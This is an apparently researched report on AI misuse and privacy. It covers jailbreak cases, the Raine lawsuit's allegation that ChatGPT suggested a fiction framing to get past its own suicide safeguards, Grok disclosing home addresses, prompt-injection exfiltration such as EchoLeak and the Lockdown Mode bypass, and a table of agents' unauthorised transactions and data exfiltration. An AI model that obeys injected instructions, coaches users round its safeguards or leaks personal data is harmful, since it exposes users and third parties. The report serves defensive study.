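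Accounts of this study disagree about when the interviews took place. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026, whereas Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024. The difference matters less than it seems because, according to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024. Most of what they saw firsthand must have involved models and safeguards that were well out of date when the study appeared in 2026.

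Interviews like these are good evidence that members used chatbots and valued them, but much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots improved a bomb. Juelich thinks earlier assessments underestimated the problem, and in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* she asks companies to test their systems against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". A news story excerpted by the link blog skybrian cites analysts and US officials who think AI is unlikely to transform terrorism quickly, since terrorist organisations usually adopt technology cautiously.

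### The Raine lawsuit

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his parents found the later conversations after his death. According to their complaint, the chatbot often told him to seek help, but also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. They allege that he got past its safeguards by presenting his requests as fiction, and that ChatGPT had suggested this by telling him it could discuss suicide for writing or world-building. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but no one intervened.

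OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer to the lawsuit that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid bypassing safeguards. The company had acknowledged when the family sued that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

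OpenAI treats the fictional framing as something the user did to the product. If the complaint is right, the product itself offered its exception for fiction to a distressed teenager, and "jailbreak" is a misleading word for what happened. An amended complaint in October 2025 also alleged that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules on conversations about suicide before releasing the model Adam used. No court had decided between these accounts by the end of 2025.

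### Broken safeguards, missing safeguards and ordinary help

It's tempting to file all of these cases under "jailbreaks", but many of them don't belong there, and the remedies differ.

In the extortion, espionage and Mexican cases, someone got past the model's safeguard against the activity. The same is true of at least part of what the former Boko Haram members described. Some criminals no longer have to bypass safeguards themselves. Check Point Research describes EvilTokens, a phishing service whose developers built in a jailbreak that customers use without seeing it. Better training, classifiers and monitoring are the obvious responses to such cases.

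Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, largely lacked a safeguard against making sexualised images of real people. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked it to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok often did so in public, in reply to plain requests. Most of the people were women, and some were children. X restricted the feature to paying users and later announced a block on such edits, after regulators in several countries had objected. Research on jailbreak resistance would have done little for the victims, because the company first had to decide that Grok should refuse such requests.

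Ordinary help that becomes harmful in context is the hardest kind to prevent. The Finnish manifesto seems to belong here, as do most of the questions asked before the Las Vegas explosion. An example from cybercrime is Bissa Scanner, a platform for breaking into websites on a large scale, with more than 900 confirmed compromises. Its operator used Claude through the standard commercial interface to read the platform's code, fix problems and improve how it collected data. Check Point found no documented jailbreak. Many of the requests could have come from any programmer, so a provider has to look at an account's activity over time.

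The Raine case could go in any of the three groups, depending on whose account is right.

### How much difference the help made

None of the cases above measures uplift directly, because none shows what the same people would have managed without a model. Anthropic assesses uplift by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has to estimate what would have happened without it.

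The strongest evidence from real cases concerns people who seem to have had little skill of their own. Faisal (2026), in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, describes a case reported by the security company SOCRadar, in which a hacker typed 1,801 orders in plain, misspelled French over nine days. A jailbroken agent wrote the attack tools and targeted more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. Researchers later found 10 GB of stolen data on the hacker's exposed server. If SOCRadar is right that the hacker had almost no technical ability, they probably couldn't have done the same alone. They could perhaps have bought ready-made tools or hired someone, but that would have taken money and contacts.

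Anthropic also examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the ability to orchestrate AI has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk attackers from the rest. This fits the SOCRadar case, but the sample excludes anyone the company failed to catch.

The larger claims call for some caution. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, and state-backed hackers were breaking into companies long before chatbots existed. Check Point's analysts think that the techniques in their cases are old, and that AI has changed the speed, the scale and the range of expertise available to one person. Those changes matter a lot. For example, a defender with an hour to respond to a stolen password is in a much worse position than one with a day. But they don't show that AI makes new kinds of attack possible.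 Anthropic and the security companies also have something to gain from impressive stories about the power of their products or the threats they sell protection against.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a randomised trial that compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. The researchers recruited 153 novices to work in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They had registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know who was in which group. The participants attempted five tasks, including a core set that modelled part of a dual-use virology procedure.

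AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (p = 0.759), or about four people against five. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, narrowly missing statistical significance (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either modestly reducing the chance of success or greatly increasing it.

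This is the best evidence available on novices, and it is a reason to doubt that high scores on biology benchmarks translate into laboratory skill. A chatbot can explain a procedure, but the person still needs manual skill and the experience to notice when something has gone wrong. The cyber cases may look so different because a coding agent can carry out the work itself, read an error message and try again.

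But the trial can't rule out a substantial effect, even for the models it tested, because so few people finished that a study of its size could easily miss a large difference. By a standard power calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% completion rate. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. People with some laboratory training are also a concern. They might get more out of the same answers than novices would, because they would know which questions to ask and could carry out the advice.

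Models have also become more capable since the summer of 2025, and people have had more practice using them. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less of their ability when jailbroken, which suggests that an attacker may also get more of that ability than before. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, and that its latest models restrict such work more tightly, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. This is evidence of what people attempt, but not of how much a current model would help them. Measuring that would require another trial, with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect.

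## Personal data that models have memorised or can look up

Advice on growing cells is of little use to someone with no laboratory skill, but anyone can use a home address. A model can obtain a stranger's details by two routes. It may have memorised them from its training text, or it may look them up during the conversation, using a search tool that reads public records, forgotten documents and the websites of data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell information about people. (A model connected to someone's mailbox or files can also leak what it reads there, but that calls for different protections.)

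The remedy depends on whether the model has memorised the data or looks it up. Retraining a model may remove a memorised phone number, but a search tool can still open a web page that lists it. Taking down the page does not remove any copy stored in the model.

### One phone number, several explanations

In August 2026, a customer of an online pharmacy sent an angry WhatsApp message to a Spanish engineer, identified only as Fernando, who had no connection to the business (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no*). When he told her so, she apologised and sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash listed his number as the pharmacy's. By October he had received at least eight calls or messages from strangers, including one about an order of mangoes and another about a used mountain bike. Most of those he could trace came from Gemini Flash, but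 in one case ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian cook looking for restaurant work.

Nobody has established where the number came from. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have appeared on business pages that ended up in the systems' data. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggests the models may have made it up. Language models don't choose digits evenly, so some combinations come up repeatedly. Google also called it a possible hallucination, or invented answer.

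An ordinary web search for the number found nothing. That makes a live lookup less likely, but the number could still have come from an old page that has since disappeared. Two rival companies' models gave the same number, which makes a shared source somewhat more likely, although models trained on similar text might also invent the same digits. Google could presumably check whether Gemini ran a search before it answered, but Fernando and the people who contacted him can't. Even a link under an answer doesn't prove that the model looked the information up, because a model can find a page that supports something it had already memorised.

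The mistake also exposed the people who wrote to him. One woman, who believed she was writing to a clinic, sent him her name, her photograph and a question about an intimate medical treatment.

### Disclosures that needed no jailbreak

*Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Harrison Dupré, December 2025) describes a test by the technology site Futurism. ("Doxxing" means publishing someone's private details without their consent.) The site gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked plainly for their addresses. Grok returned a correct, current home address for ten of them, an out-of-date one for seven and a correct work address for four. In a dozen other cases it returned details of somebody else, often in a list of people with similar names. It refused outright once. (These counts total 34, so at least one reply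 must be counted twice.) Grok also often supplied phone numbers, email addresses and the names of relatives without being asked.

Futurism's sample of 33 names was too small to support a precise rate. Even if the names were chosen at random, the true share of current home addresses could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 47%. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests, which shows that a safeguard was feasible. Grok's model card, in which xAI describes the system and its protections, mentioned filters for harmful requests but didn't list requests for personal information among them. xAI's terms of service forbade users to violate a person's privacy, but the company apparently had no matching rule for the model.

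At least some of the addresses probably came from live search, since Futurism's screenshots show a data broker credited as the source. Sherman (2026) points this out in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

The following May, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out real people's phone numbers. One of them, an Israeli software developer, started getting customer service calls because of Gemini, like Fernando. The article covered research by Yael Eiger, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, into how people can use chatbots to find information about individuals. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes the research as ongoing.

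Guo's article prompted Matt Novak to test five chatbots on himself for the news site Gizmodo. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave him a former address and a phone number he had used for many years before moving to Australia. Both seem to have come from a PDF of a public records request he made to a US agency in 2016. When he asked for another number, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak.

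Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give Matt Novak his own phone number. He told Grok that it was a matter of life and death. He told Claude, as if he were someone else, that Novak had once given him the number and he had forgotten it. Neither story worked. But the protection was patchy. Perplexity hid his email address but gave out his username on the messaging app Signal. Gemini named him when given one of his phone numbers, which did no harm in this case because he gives that number out freely.

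Grok disclosed addresses in December but refused to give a phone number the following year. xAI may have changed the product, or Grok may treat journalists differently from people who aren't public figures. One man's test isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it suggests that results like these go out of date quickly and that a provider should repeat such tests whenever it changes the model or the search tool.

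Jailbreak resistance was mostly irrelevant here, as it was with the photographs that Grok altered, because people just asked. A provider has to decide which details the product should withhold, then test it with plain requests about ordinary people, with search switched on. It should also count wrong answers as failures, since an incorrect address can send a stalker to the wrong person's home. Screening for malicious intent wouldn't have helped Fernando, because the people who got his number were looking for a pharmacy, a clinic or a bicycle shop.

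### What it means for a model to memorise something

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each passage of its training text a little more probable. Although the model doesn't keep a readable copy of the text, these adjustments can add up until it can reproduce a passage word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a training example extractably memorised if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Researchers also use a broader test, discoverable memorisation, in which they give the model the real text that came just before the passage and check whether it continues correctly. This test finds more memorised text, but most outsiders don't have the real text to start from.

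The first well-known demonstration on a large language model was *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues. They recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Of these, 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. Researchers then began to study how to clean training data to reduce the problem, and removing duplicates has since become a normal part of preparing the data.

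Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages of memorised training text from ChatGPT for about $200. This showed that the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot had not hidden what the model had memorised, contrary to what many people had assumed. In the sample they examined, 16.9% of the outputs contained memorised personal data. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing, and ChatGPT later began to refuse the kind of request they had used. They pointed out that this blocked one way of reaching the data but did not remove it from the model.

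How often a personal detail appears in the training text greatly affects whether a model reveals it. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) studied seven small, older open models that had all trained on the same public collection of text. The collection includes emails from the energy company Enron, which contain thousands of real people's contact details. They collected 315,000 replies from the models and checked them against the 86,689 Enron addresses known to be in the training data.

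| Times the address occurs in the training data | Addresses | Recovered at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The risk hardly changes over the first few repetitions, then climbs steeply. An address in an email signature can easily appear 50 times, because every quoted reply copies it.

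Larger models also store more, probably because they have room for specific details as well as general patterns. Four of the seven models had the same design and saw the same data in the same order, so they can be compared fairly directly. The average number of real addresses per 5,000 prompts rose from 6 with 160 million parameters to 263 with 1.4 billion.

### Memorised or guessed

If a company's email addresses all consist of a first name, a dot and a surname, a language model can guess an employee's address from their name without having seen the address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that such guesses explain most of the leaks that earlier researchers counted as memorisation.

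They tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. For each email address or phone number, they measured how much of it the prompt had already revealed. The score is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer. If the prompt contains eight consecutive digits of a ten-digit number, for example, the score is 0.8. They counted successes only where the score was below a chosen threshold.

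In one test the researchers gave the largest model the text that came just before each detail in its training data. It completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. But when it completed an email address correctly, the prompt already contained 90% of the address on average, compared with 50% when it failed. Many of the phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers excluded prompts that revealed half or more of the answer, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

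In another test they gave the models a name and asked for the person's email address. Roughly 80% of the successes were Gmail addresses, most of which closely resembled the name. The best evidence for guessing is that, when the prompt contained strong hints, the models also reconstructed some addresses that they can't have memorised because those addresses had never been in their training data.

Makhlouf and colleagues used prompts with no information about any particular person and counted how many real addresses the models produced. GPT-J, the largest model they tested at 6 billion parameters, produced an average of 374 per 5,000 prompts. They acknowledge that the model may have built an address from a company's naming pattern instead of copying it, but they count it either way because it reveals a real person's contact details.

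The two papers agree more than their abstracts suggest, since both find that counting everything that looks like personal data greatly exaggerates the problem. When Makhlouf and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with one model, it wrote an average of 1,632 strings that looked like email addresses, and only 27 matched real ones from the Enron data. Luo and colleagues also ran a test without hints, and describe the leakage, which was under 0.3% of what the model wrote, as negligible. But their results list 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers from the largest model. Some of the addresses were generic business ones, and some of the phone numbers may be coincidences, since there are only so many valid numbers. Even a low rate of leakage still matters to anyone whose private number was on that list.

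Guessing also can't easily explain the table above. If the models had only followed Enron's naming pattern, an address that occurred once should have been about as easy to produce as one that occurred 50 times, provided the model knew the name. Instead, the recovery rate was more than 150 times higher for the most repeated group. Luo and colleagues' method may also miss some real memorisation. The strict version of their test excludes an address made up of someone's name when the prompt contains that name, even if the model has memorised the address, because the prompt already reveals most of it.

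Both explanations are probably right for different data. Luo and colleagues have good evidence that a model of this type rarely supplies a named person's details from memory unless the prompt already reveals most of them, which makes a stalker who has only a name less of a worry. Makhlouf and colleagues show that models do reproduce details repeated many times in the training data, though mostly at random. Neither group tested a current commercial model. Those models are much larger, which should increase memorisation, but they are also trained on cleaner data and have learned to refuse. Outsiders can't check the training text to find out which effect is stronger.

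### Keeping personal data out of the model

Removing duplicates from the training data is the easiest defence, and it often improves the model too. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about ten times less often. But most tools look for repeated documents or long repeated passages, so they can miss an email signature that appears in hundreds of otherwise different messages, and a phone number is too short for them to detect.

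Developers can also search for personal data and delete it, as the Olmo 3 team did with its PDFs. Software can easily find phone numbers by their format, but it needs the context of the page to tell a hospital's number from a patient's. Filters therefore remove useful information or leave private details in, depending on how strict they are. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't be applied to a model that people have already downloaded.

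Differential privacy offers something that filtering can't, which is a mathematical limit on how much any single record can affect the finished model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If both ε and δ are zero, the model learns nothing from the record. At ε = 2, including the record can make any given result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. An attacker who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that your record was in the training data could become at most about 88% confident, however closely they study the model. To provide this protection, the software limits how much each record can change the weights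 at each training step and then adds random noise.

Google used differential privacy from the start of training for VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters that it released in September 2025. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with δ no greater than about one in nine billion. Google's researchers detected no memorisation when they gave the model the openings of passages from its training data. However, in Google's own comparison, it performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The method also needs a great deal of extra computing.

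VaultGemma's guarantee is also weaker than it may seem, because a "record" is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If your phone number appears in ten sequences, the limit for all ten together is ε = 20, which allows a likelihood to change by a factor of about 485 million and gives no protection in practice. The details that Makhlouf and colleagues recovered most often were heavily repeated, and this kind of guarantee protects such details least. Differential privacy therefore works best on data that developers have already deduplicated.

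### Removing it afterwards

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain text. The only sure method is to retrain the model without that text, but no developer will do that for every removal request because one training run takes weeks. Faster methods train the model a little further so that it stops producing the text, or edit the weights that seem to store it.

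These methods tend to hide information without fully removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary compression of the weights raised the share of supposedly removed knowledge that models retained from about 21% to 83%. People often compress open-weight models to run them on cheaper computers, so this can happen without anyone trying to recover the data. Removing some records can also expose others. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found that removing the examples most at risk in image classifiers made other, previously safe examples vulnerable.

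Researchers usually choose what to edit in a model by looking at what it has leaked, but Luo and colleagues point out that the model may have guessed a leaked address from the owner's name. In that case, there may be no stored copy to delete, and the model can make the same guess again.

Unlearning is still useful to a developer that controls the only copy of a model and can test the result, but it isn't good evidence that the information is gone.

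### Refusing and filtering

None of the defences above affects live search. A model that had memorised no personal data could still open an old PDF and repeat the phone number in it. To prevent this, a provider needs rules about what the model may say and checks on its output before the user sees it. The provider could also block the search tool from opening data brokers' sites, which would remove the most convenient source whatever the user typed.

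OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec required its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people even when it is available online, but allowed them to give out a public official's office number. By that standard, ChatGPT probably should not have given Novak his old home address. xAI's problem in December 2025 seems to have been that it had no such rule, whereas OpenAI had one that its model didn't follow reliably.

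Refusals also affect people with good reasons to ask, such as those looking for a lost relative or trying to find out who keeps calling them. The model can't tell them apart from a stalker, who may give the same explanation. The harm from a wrongly disclosed address can be severe and impossible to undo, while someone with a legitimate reason can often write to a workplace or ask a mutual acquaintance. This is a strong argument for a fairly strict rule on home addresses, but a weaker one for business numbers, which people publish because they want calls.

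An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. It can look for anything formatted like a phone number, use a classifier to judge whether the details are private, or compare the answer with a list of specific details to block. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) warned in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that a filter for exact copies lets slightly altered ones through. A list would suit Fernando, who never wants his number to appear as a business contact. The provider would then have to keep a record of the details people want it to forget, though it could store them in scrambled form.

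Blocking names is much cruder. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Several other names had the same effect, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as guilty of bribery. A block like this stops false claims about one person, but it also prevents true and useful answers about that person and about everyone else with the same name.

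### Public but scattered

Public addresses used to take more effort to find. Sherman thinks the usual defence of a chatbot that gives one out, that the information was already public, ignores this. Getting an address from a paper record meant knowing roughly where the person lived, visiting a government office and perhaps waiting. Data brokers reduced this to typing a name and paying a small fee. A chatbot can remove much of the remaining work by searching several sources and comparing the results.

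In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's" home address. All four refused. This is weak evidence of protection, because the question named nobody and the models had no address to give. Futurism's test with real names is more informative. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find a home address. Gemini named particular data brokers and several types of public record. ChatGPT described similar sources in more general terms, with more warnings, and named ten brokers when he asked for them.

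It is hard to say how much harm these answers do. Sherman acknowledges that an ordinary search engine also leads people to data brokers, and he mainly blames the brokers. A chatbot that only lists well-known websites probably gives little extra help. It gives more when it does the searching and returns a current address along with the names of someone's children, as Grok did.

In *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), a study of doxxing in mainland China, participants described how attackers combined details that were harmless or already public, such as a username or an old post, and tied them to a real name or address. One man's full name and home address had appeared in a magazine's list of contributors. A woman said that her university's website, which listed students' awards and activities, had made her details "completely searchable". The attackers did this work without chatbots, but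 AI search makes it easier.

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected the problem of gathering scattered personal details, and estimates that only 0.2% of the published work it reviewed dealt with it. It gives the example of Weibo, a Chinese social network with 256 million daily users, whose AI search summarised people's posts. In April 2025 users found that searching for an account could bring up personal details, and some suspected that the summaries drew on private posts too.

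Deciding whether a disclosure is appropriate takes judgement about who is asking, what they might do and what the person concerned would expect. Mireshghallah, in *From Black and White to Gray*, notes that over two years models' scores on one test of this judgement, ConfAIde-Tier4, barely changed, while their scores on a difficult mathematics test rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. This is only one benchmark, and Mireshghallah helped to create it, but the result is a reason not to expect smarter models to solve the problem by themselves.

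A provider can avoid some of these judgements by treating combinations of personal details as sensitive. A model could summarise someone's published work and give their office number, but decline to link a private person's name to a home address, daily routine or family, even if each detail is on a public page. This would frustrate some legitimate users. It would also leave the original pages online, so the law on data brokers matters too. California, for example, lets residents send a single deletion request to all registered brokers, and required brokers to start processing those requests in August 2026.

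European law treats public information about people as personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and, in certain circumstances, to have data erased, for example if a company processed it unlawfully or no longer needs it. There are exceptions, including for freedom of expression. A company normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the request is complex.

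In 2014, in a case against Google in Spain, the EU's highest court held that a search engine may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name even when the page itself is lawful and stays online. It reasoned in part that a search by name gives anyone a structured profile of a person, drawn from scattered information that would otherwise be very difficult to put together. The same reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to a chatbot that writes the profile itself.

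It is less clear how the law applies to a model's weights. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Regulators have to judge each case, and a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, intentionally or not, is insignificant. The disagreement between Luo and Makhlouf therefore has legal consequences, because a developer is in a stronger position if its model only guesses the data than if the model has stored it.

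Petrini told El País that Fernando could use the GDPR to ask Google and OpenAI to remove his number. A filter could probably block the number, wherever it came from. Correcting a false statement is harder. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and couldn't block it without blocking everything else ChatGPT might say about the person.

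## Private files, messages and accounts that a model can read

A filter could stop ChatGPT from giving strangers Fernando's phone number, but it couldn't sensibly stop an assistant from reading that number in Fernando's own email, because he may want the assistant to find it. People connect models to their mailboxes, shared folders, chat histories and browsers so that the models can read what is there. The private data is then in the model's input, complete and up to date, whether or not the model has memorised any of it.

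The attacker may also be someone other than the user. Through prompt injection, a stranger can use an email, a web page or a shared document to give instructions to someone else's assistant. A rule against revealing private details isn't enough, because the user is allowed to see their own mail. The model also has to distinguish the user's requests from instructions written by others.

### Three conditions for a leak

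The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes this kind of theft possible. The system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send data out.

Suppose a school secretary has an AI assistant that can read the school's mailbox and send replies. The mailbox contains a parent's letter about a child's illness and an advertisement for coach trips, in which a stranger has hidden a request for that letter. When the secretary asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads both messages, treats the hidden request as an instruction from the secretary, and emails the letter to the coach company.

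If the school keeps medical letters in a folder that the assistant can't open, the assistant may still obey the stranger, but it has no letter to send. If the assistant reads only messages written by staff, it never receives the stranger's request. If it can't send anything, the secretary may get a strange summary, but the assistant can't send the letter outside the school.

In practice it is hard to be sure that a condition is absent. A member of staff may forward the advertisement. An assistant without an email tool may still be able to load a picture from a website, and any request to an outside website can carry information. Removing one condition also prevents only the leak, not other harm. An assistant that can't send data out might still delete a file or give the secretary a false summary because of something it read.

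### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, met all three conditions in January 2025, when researchers at the start-up Aim Security found a flaw they named EchoLeak. An attacker could obtain internal information by emailing a Copilot user, who did not have to click on anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, lists emails, spreadsheets and chats among the data at risk.

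Microsoft classified the flaw as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and it received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft's entry in the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, lists it as an injection flaw, a broad category that also includes older attacks on databases.

The repair took about five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was very long for such a flaw. He said one reason was that Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found related weaknesses in May. It made the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports Microsoft's statement that it had no evidence of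 anyone exploiting the flaw, which is reassuring, though the statement comes from the company whose product was at fault.

Gruss blamed the design of AI agents in general, because they handle trusted and untrusted text in "the same 'thought process'". Aim sells protection for such agents, but David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, who has no such product to sell, gives much the same diagnosis.

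Microsoft also offers customers two settings that each remove a condition. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* describes one that stops Copilot from processing external emails, which removes much of the untrusted text, and another that keeps it away from emails labelled as sensitive, which removes some of the private data. Both make Copilot less useful. For example, it can't summarise a customer's emailed complaint if it ignores external email.

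### Lockdown Mode and its bypass

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode tries to remove the third condition by restricting the connections through which ChatGPT could send data to an attacker. OpenAI offered this optional setting to organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Fixed rules in the software enforce the restrictions, so an attacker can't lift them by manipulating the model.

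Users give up a lot in return. With the setting on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. It can't carry out long research projects, act as an agent, download files for analysis or show most images from the web. OpenAI recommends the setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and says most people don't need it. Willison (2026) welcomed the approach but inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief.

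The setting has gaps that users could easily overlook. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, it doesn't stop injected instructions from reaching the model and can't keep them from distorting an answer. It also doesn't change network access in the coding tool Codex. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, it doesn't automatically switch off every connected app, so administrators have to decide which apps and actions are safe.

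In November 2026 Check Point disclosed a way around the restrictions in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The feature that displays previews of web pages inside ChatGPT could still let data out. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that an attacker could have stolen chat messages, and that in the desktop app this required no click from the user. The same flaw could also have helped an attacker show fake update notices and deliver malware.

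OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, before Check Point published its findings. It made the fix on its own side, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI forced to patch after experts bypass ChatGPT 'lockdown mode'*. About a week before Check Point's disclosure, another company, Parameter Labs, had described a different flaw in the same component, one that let an attacker take over a user's account.

Training the model better would not have closed this route. The principle behind Lockdown Mode still seems right, but OpenAI has to block every connection, including those in features that have little to do with the model.

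### Limiting access and asking first

Most people won't accept a setting as strict as Lockdown Mode, so providers also use milder limits. The simplest is least access, giving an assistant only the files and tools its current task requires. An assistant that books meetings needs the calendar but probably not the tax folder.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested this with seL4, a small operating-system core that can enforce such limits. The researchers gave an agent banking and office-messaging tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The model saw the same list of tools in every setup, but under least access the operating system refused to run tools the agent had no permission to use. Attacks then succeeded in 6–7% of cases, compared with 46–49% when the agent could use every tool. The model, GPT-4o mini, is old and small, so the higher figure is a poor guide to current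 products. The reduction is more informative, because the operating system blocks a forbidden action whether or not the model has been fooled. The remaining attacks presumably needed only tools that the agent was allowed to use.

Access can also change during a task. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes a monitor that withdraws some tools once the model has read untrusted text and restores them in a new session. In one example, the monitor stops the agent from loading images after the agent opens an email. This blocks one way to leak data, but the user also loses the pictures in legitimate emails.

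Limiting an assistant to the access each task needs takes the user time to set up and is somewhat less convenient. Someone has to decide what each task needs, and the assistant will sometimes fail because it can't open a file it needs. These decisions can be fine-grained. OpenAI, for example, advises administrators that reading from a trusted app is less risky than writing to one, because an attacker may be able to see what is written, but that reading can still bring sensitive data into the conversation.

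Another common safeguard is to have the assistant ask before it sends a message or spends money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some evidence on how well this works. OpenAI put its models in realistic workplace software and gave them deliberately difficult tasks, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval.

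| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

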